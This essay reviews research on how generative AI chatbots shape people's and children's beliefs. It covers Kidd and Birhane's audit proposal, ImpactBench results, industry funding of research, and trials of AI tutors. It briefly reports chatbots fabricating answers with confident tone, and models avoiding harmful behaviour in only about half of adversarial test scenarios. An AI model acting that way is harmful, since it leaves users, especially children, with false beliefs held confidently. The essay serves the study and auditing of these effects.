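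### An audit of errors and trust together

Kidd and Birhane propose that independent audits measure how often a system produces fabrications and bias, how knowledgeable users think it is, and how much they trust its answers. Auditors could use these measurements to estimate how the system would affect people's beliefs before they used it.

The invented numbers below illustrate why an error rate alone can mislead.

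| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 answers | 10 | 4 |
| Share of errors that users believe | 30% | 90% |
| False beliefs per 100 answers | 3 | 3.6 |

Chatbot B makes fewer than half as many errors as Chatbot A, but leaves its users with more false beliefs. It would leave them with fewer than A does only if they believed fewer than 75% of its errors. A company could therefore improve its model and still undo the benefit if its promotion led users to believe more of the remaining errors.

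However, the same numbers show a gap in the proposal. If users believe each chatbot's correct answers as often as its errors, chatbot A produces 27 true beliefs per 100 answers and chatbot B about 86. Most people would be better off with B, but an audit that counted only false beliefs would rank it lower. An auditor also needs to know how often users believe correct answers, and a good chatbot would be one whose users believe it mainly when it is right.

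Trust is also hard to measure by asking, because someone may give a chatbot a low rating and still act on what it tells them. A more convincing audit would mix errors in with correct answers, test what people believed a week later, and then tell them which answers were wrong. It would also need to report results by group, because Kidd and Birhane think fabrications and stereotypes do the most harm to marginalised people, and an average could hide this.

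ImpactBench, released in October 2026, is the closest large-scale equivalent to such an audit. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took 809 measures of behaviour from 26 benchmarks, including ones on hallucination and on calibration in high-stakes subjects. They wrote three scenarios for each measure, each with a teenage and an adult version, and ran them on ten leading models, producing 48,540 conversations. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the evaluations that tested for it, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of those that tested for that. The scenarios were designed to push the models towards failure, so these figures don't show how often the models fail in everyday use.

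The users in these conversations were also AI models, and another AI judged the results. The judge's verdict matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, so the scoring is reasonably sound. Because simulated users have no beliefs to distort, ImpactBench covers the half of Kidd and Birhane's proposal that concerns the system's behaviour, but not the half that concerns people's trust.

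Cathy O'Neil, a podcast host and auditor who gave feedback on the 2023 article, argues in a 2026 Lawfare podcast episode that an audit can't be reduced to a checklist, and discusses where audits risk creating a false sense of security. A pass mark that companies could advertise might have that effect. If the mark raised users' trust faster than errors fell, the audit would worsen the problem Kidd and Birhane designed it to measure.

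### Who pays and who sees the data

Beyond the audits, Kidd and Birhane ask for resources to teach the public, policymakers and scientists what generative AI can really do. They don't say who should pay, and neither their article nor Kidd's comments to the *Wall Street Journal* call for research funding that is independent of AI companies. Kidd's own lab has received money from Google, according to her Stochastic Labs resident biography. The supporters she and Birhane acknowledge in the article are foundations and DARPA.

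Other researchers do object to company money. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies are a major funder of research on their own products, and also generate and control the data that this research needs. Matias and Epps (2025), in *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, apply this criticism to OpenAI's offer of "up to $2 million" for research on safety and well-being. They call the sum a pittance, and argue that the research can't succeed while companies withhold the necessary information.

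Google's latest gift, a smaller one, is $100,000 in unrestricted funding for a study of safeguards on chatbots that people use for companionship and emotional support, according to the University of Washington's *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety* (2026). Researchers at Washington and Carnegie Mellon will examine the protections that lawmakers and companies are putting in place, and they can do much of that from public documents. Measuring how a chatbot changes its users' beliefs over several months would be much easier with the company's own records, which funding alone doesn't provide.

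In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the independent evaluator METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. No outsider could have made that estimate as well from public information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check the most important part of the case.

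Outside auditing is about to become more common in the United States. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know those standards. An auditor could include Kidd and Birhane's measure of user trust, but the company that hires the auditor may have a say in what the auditor examines.

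## Children and education

In their 2023 article, Kidd and Birhane treat research on children's beliefs as especially urgent. They expect children to be more vulnerable than adults because children more readily attribute human qualities to technology and their knowledge is less settled. The article cites no study to support either reason. Later experiments support parts of the argument, but one from Kidd's lab suggests that shielding children from every error could make them worse at catching errors.

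Unsettled knowledge could make children easier to mislead but also easier to correct. A seven-year-old whose chatbot says that bats are birds may know nothing that contradicts it, but she will probably hear otherwise at school within a few years. On Kidd's account, the important factor is how sure she feels in the meantime. Orticio, Meyer and Kidd (2024), in *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, cite evidence that young children tend to be overconfident and that preschoolers rarely look for more information when what they see conflicts with what someone has told them.

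Kidd has said little in public about AI in schools, and the 2023 article doesn't discuss classrooms. Her lab's work on how children decide what to believe is the best guide to her thinking, though neither of the two most relevant studies used AI.

### Whom children believe

In *Children Use the Relative Confidence of People With Conflicting Perspectives*, Baer, Engelmann and Kidd (2025) asked 92 children aged 5 to 10 to help a monster detective find a culprit. Four suspects stood in a row and differed in one feature, such as how many spots they had. Two witnesses then gave recorded testimony. A confident witness spoke quickly and loudly and claimed to be really sure, while a hesitant one spoke slowly and said "maybe" and "I guess". When the witnesses disagreed, there was always a suspect between the two they had picked, so a child could side with either witness or compromise.

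Children of all ages tended to follow the more confident witness. Those aged 5 to 7 did so in 54% of trials and those aged 8 to 10 in 60%, compared with 25% by chance. Age made more difference when the witnesses sounded equally confident. The older group then chose the compromise in 48% of trials, but the younger group did so in only 23%, no better than chance. Baer and colleagues estimate that children begin to combine equally confident accounts at a little over eight years old.

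If this carries over to chatbots, a child may believe a chatbot that flatly says an animal is a fish over a parent who says "I think it's a mammal, but I'm not sure." However, the children in the experiment had little information besides how confident the witnesses sounded. Birch, Severson and Baimel (2020) gave 662 children aged 3 to 12 information about whether people's confidence had been justified before. From about the age of four, children preferred a confident person who had been right to one who had been wrong.

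The University of Montana's *UM Research Studies How Children Decide Who and What to Trust* (2026) describes newer research, also involving Severson, which found that both adults and children confuse poise with expertise, and that children start to become more discerning by about age eight. Baer and colleagues tested no adults, so their results can't show that children are more easily swayed than adults.

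### Errors a child can catch

Children can use a source's past accuracy to judge it only if they notice its errors. In their first experiment, Orticio and colleagues had 60 children aged 4 to 6 judge 12 statements about animals in an e-book. All the statements were true for half the children, while the other half got four that were plainly false, such as a claim that zebras have red and green stripes.

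The next chapter introduced an invented alien species, the zorpies, and claimed that all of them have exactly three eyes under their glasses. The screen showed 20 zorpies in dark glasses, and children could remove as many pairs as they liked before accepting or rejecting the claim. Children who had seen only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average, and those who had seen false statements checked 6.63. The averages overstate the typical difference, which was about one zorpie, because some children in the second group checked all or nearly all 20. The result held when the researchers capped the count at eight.

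A second experiment, with 62 children aged 4 to 7, replaced the e-book with an imitation search engine that read out each result in a different voice. Between 0% and 80% of the animal statements were false. The more false statements children heard, the more zorpies they checked, and the effect was stronger in older children. They were apparently judging the results as a whole, since no single speaker had a track record.

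The zorpie claim was true, but extra checking would have helped if it had been false. If two of the 20 zorpies had only two eyes, a child who checked two zorpies would have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the exceptions, and a child who checked seven would have a 59% chance. The false statements didn't make the children cynical, since nearly all the children ended up accepting the true claim.

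A filtered service meant to show children nothing false would leave them poorly prepared for the errors that got through. No filter is perfect, and the children who had seen only true statements checked the least. Orticio and colleagues suggest "controlled but imperfect" environments, in which children meet some errors that they can detect and check. They think adults should focus more on teaching children where to look for evidence and how to weigh it, and less on controlling everything they see.

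The experiments don't support letting children learn from a chatbot's chance mistakes. The false statements about animals contradicted the pictures beside them, and Orticio and colleagues expect that children would not become more sceptical after errors they can't detect. If a chatbot names the wrong builder of a bridge, a child has no picture to check the answer against. If the chatbot's errors are rare and plausible, it will seem to the child like the e-book in which everything was true. Better chatbots could therefore make children check less, just as they might make adults complacent.

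Evan Orticio, a doctoral student in Kidd's lab, applied the findings to chatbots in *Kids See a Lot More Misinformation Than We Think* (Scientific American, June 2025). He advises parents to question a suspicious AI summary aloud, show children how to compare it with other sources, and ask them how they would find out what is right. He also suggests telling children that AI is often wrong because it guesses which words should come next. This last suggestion has aged badly, because a child who tests a chatbot on ordinary homework questions in late 2026 will mostly get correct answers and may decide that the parent is unreliable. Warning her that a chatbot can sound just as sure when it is wrong would be safer.

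### Chatbots that seem to know things

In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025), 23 children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda that ran on GPT-4. Each child was meant to do this with Fluffo alone, with a parent alone, and with both. The children then answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, scored out of five in each category.

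| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Having emotions | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Fluffo's scores came closest to the parent's on knowing, the measure that matters most to Kidd's argument. Only two of the children had used a chatbot before, so they had formed this impression quickly. Some of their answers may have been reasonable, since Fluffo did work what they told it into the story.

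Kim and colleagues didn't test older children or adults. They base the claim that younger children anthropomorphize more on earlier studies, in which 5- and 6-year-olds often attributed richer mental lives to robots and voice assistants than older children and adolescents did. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether children who think Fluffo knows a lot are more likely to believe its false statements.

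The researchers also measured brain activity, with usable data from at most 18 children. Those who most strongly believed that Fluffo could see and hear showed more activity in a region involved in thinking about other minds when they were alone with it, and less when a parent joined in. Kim and colleagues suggest that the parent helped them make sense of the chatbot. But the session with both the parent and Fluffo always came last, so the children may just have got used to Fluffo. Kim and colleagues' recommendation that parents take part is sensible and close to Orticio's advice, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

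A chatbot that seems human might also help children learn. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) argue that anthropomorphism can motivate students but also lead them to trust false answers as well as true ones. They report no new data. Their evidence for the benefit comes from teaching materials without AI, such as drawings of blood platelets with arms and legs. Moderately humanlike drawings increased students' motivation and helped them remember and apply what they had learned, but students given the most humanlike drawings did no better than those given the least humanlike ones. A drawing can't answer questions, so these studies are weak evidence about a talking tutor. The evidence for misplaced trust is also indirect, since much of it concerns voice assistants and self-driving cars.

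Reinecke and colleagues propose protecting students through inoculation, in which people see a weak dose of misinformation and then learn why it is false. For example, a teacher might show a class an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* that discusses a scene Shakespeare never wrote, and then point out the error. Orticio and colleagues want similar supervised practice with errors, but they are sceptical of inoculation itself. They cite evidence that it stops working within 48 hours unless someone reinforces it, and they note that researchers have rarely tested it on young children. Reinecke and colleagues cite studies in which the protection lasted longer.

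### Trials of AI tutors

In two randomized trials reported in 2026, students with AI tutors made a substantial gain in Sierra Leone and a small one in Tennessee.

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the Sierra Leone trial, which enrolled 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which is designed to ask questions more than give answers, in about half their lessons. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than the other classes' scores, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics trials, lists 1,637 students at the final test but only 1,423 with results from both tests.

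In Google DeepMind's announcement, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Ghahramani (2026) equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That sounds more dramatic than ten percentile places because typical progress in those countries is slow. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

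The Tennessee trial lasted two school years and covered 18 middle schools. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in daily remedial mathematics sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

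Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the issue with AI as a good tutor is that "most students don't use it that way." Younger children may use such tools even less. *Access is Not Enough*, a 2026 report on two trials in elementary schools, found that nearly half of the children assigned to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it.

The way teachers used the tutor probably explains much of the difference in results between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around Gemini, had students work with it in pairs and then led a class discussion. In Tennessee, students mostly had to decide to ask for help. Many Tennessee students without Khanmigo also used other practice software, while the Sierra Leone comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain in Sierra Leone may partly come from the devices and the pair work. The Tennessee students were all in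 remedial sessions, and in Sierra Leone the students who started out stronger gained more.

AI help can also leave students worse off, perhaps because they let the AI do work they needed to do themselves. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on exams taken without it. Students who used a version limited to tutoring did not do worse.

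But limits on AI access don't always help. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor raised the test scores of 334 university students by 0.23 standard deviations, and that unrestricted access worked better than making them read on their own first. The students were rewarded for doing well on the exam, which may have given them more reason to learn from the tutor's answers.

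### Why test scores don't settle Kidd's question

Kidd is concerned with false beliefs that people hold confidently, which an ordinary test doesn't distinguish from gaps in knowledge. For example, two students might each lose a mark for failing to work out 6 ÷ ½, one because she knows she is unsure and leaves the answer blank, the other because a chatbot told him the answer is 3 and he feels certain of it. On Kidd's account, the second student is much less likely to ask again. A class's average could also rise while a few students picked up lasting errors, especially about things that weren't on the test.

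The AI tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee also gave students few answers. Gemini gave a direct solution in only 2.1% of its messages, and Khanmigo's designers set it up to withhold answers. Students were practising mathematics, where they can often check a result, and in Sierra Leone a teacher reviewed the material with them afterwards. Kidd's argument is about people who ask a question out of curiosity, get a complete answer and stop looking. The children she worries about most are also probably younger than the teenagers in these trials and asking at home.

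The Sierra Leone researchers are well placed to study this because they recorded 113,344 messages between students and Gemini. They could look for factual mistakes in Gemini's messages, then ask the students who saw those mistakes what they now believe and how sure they are.
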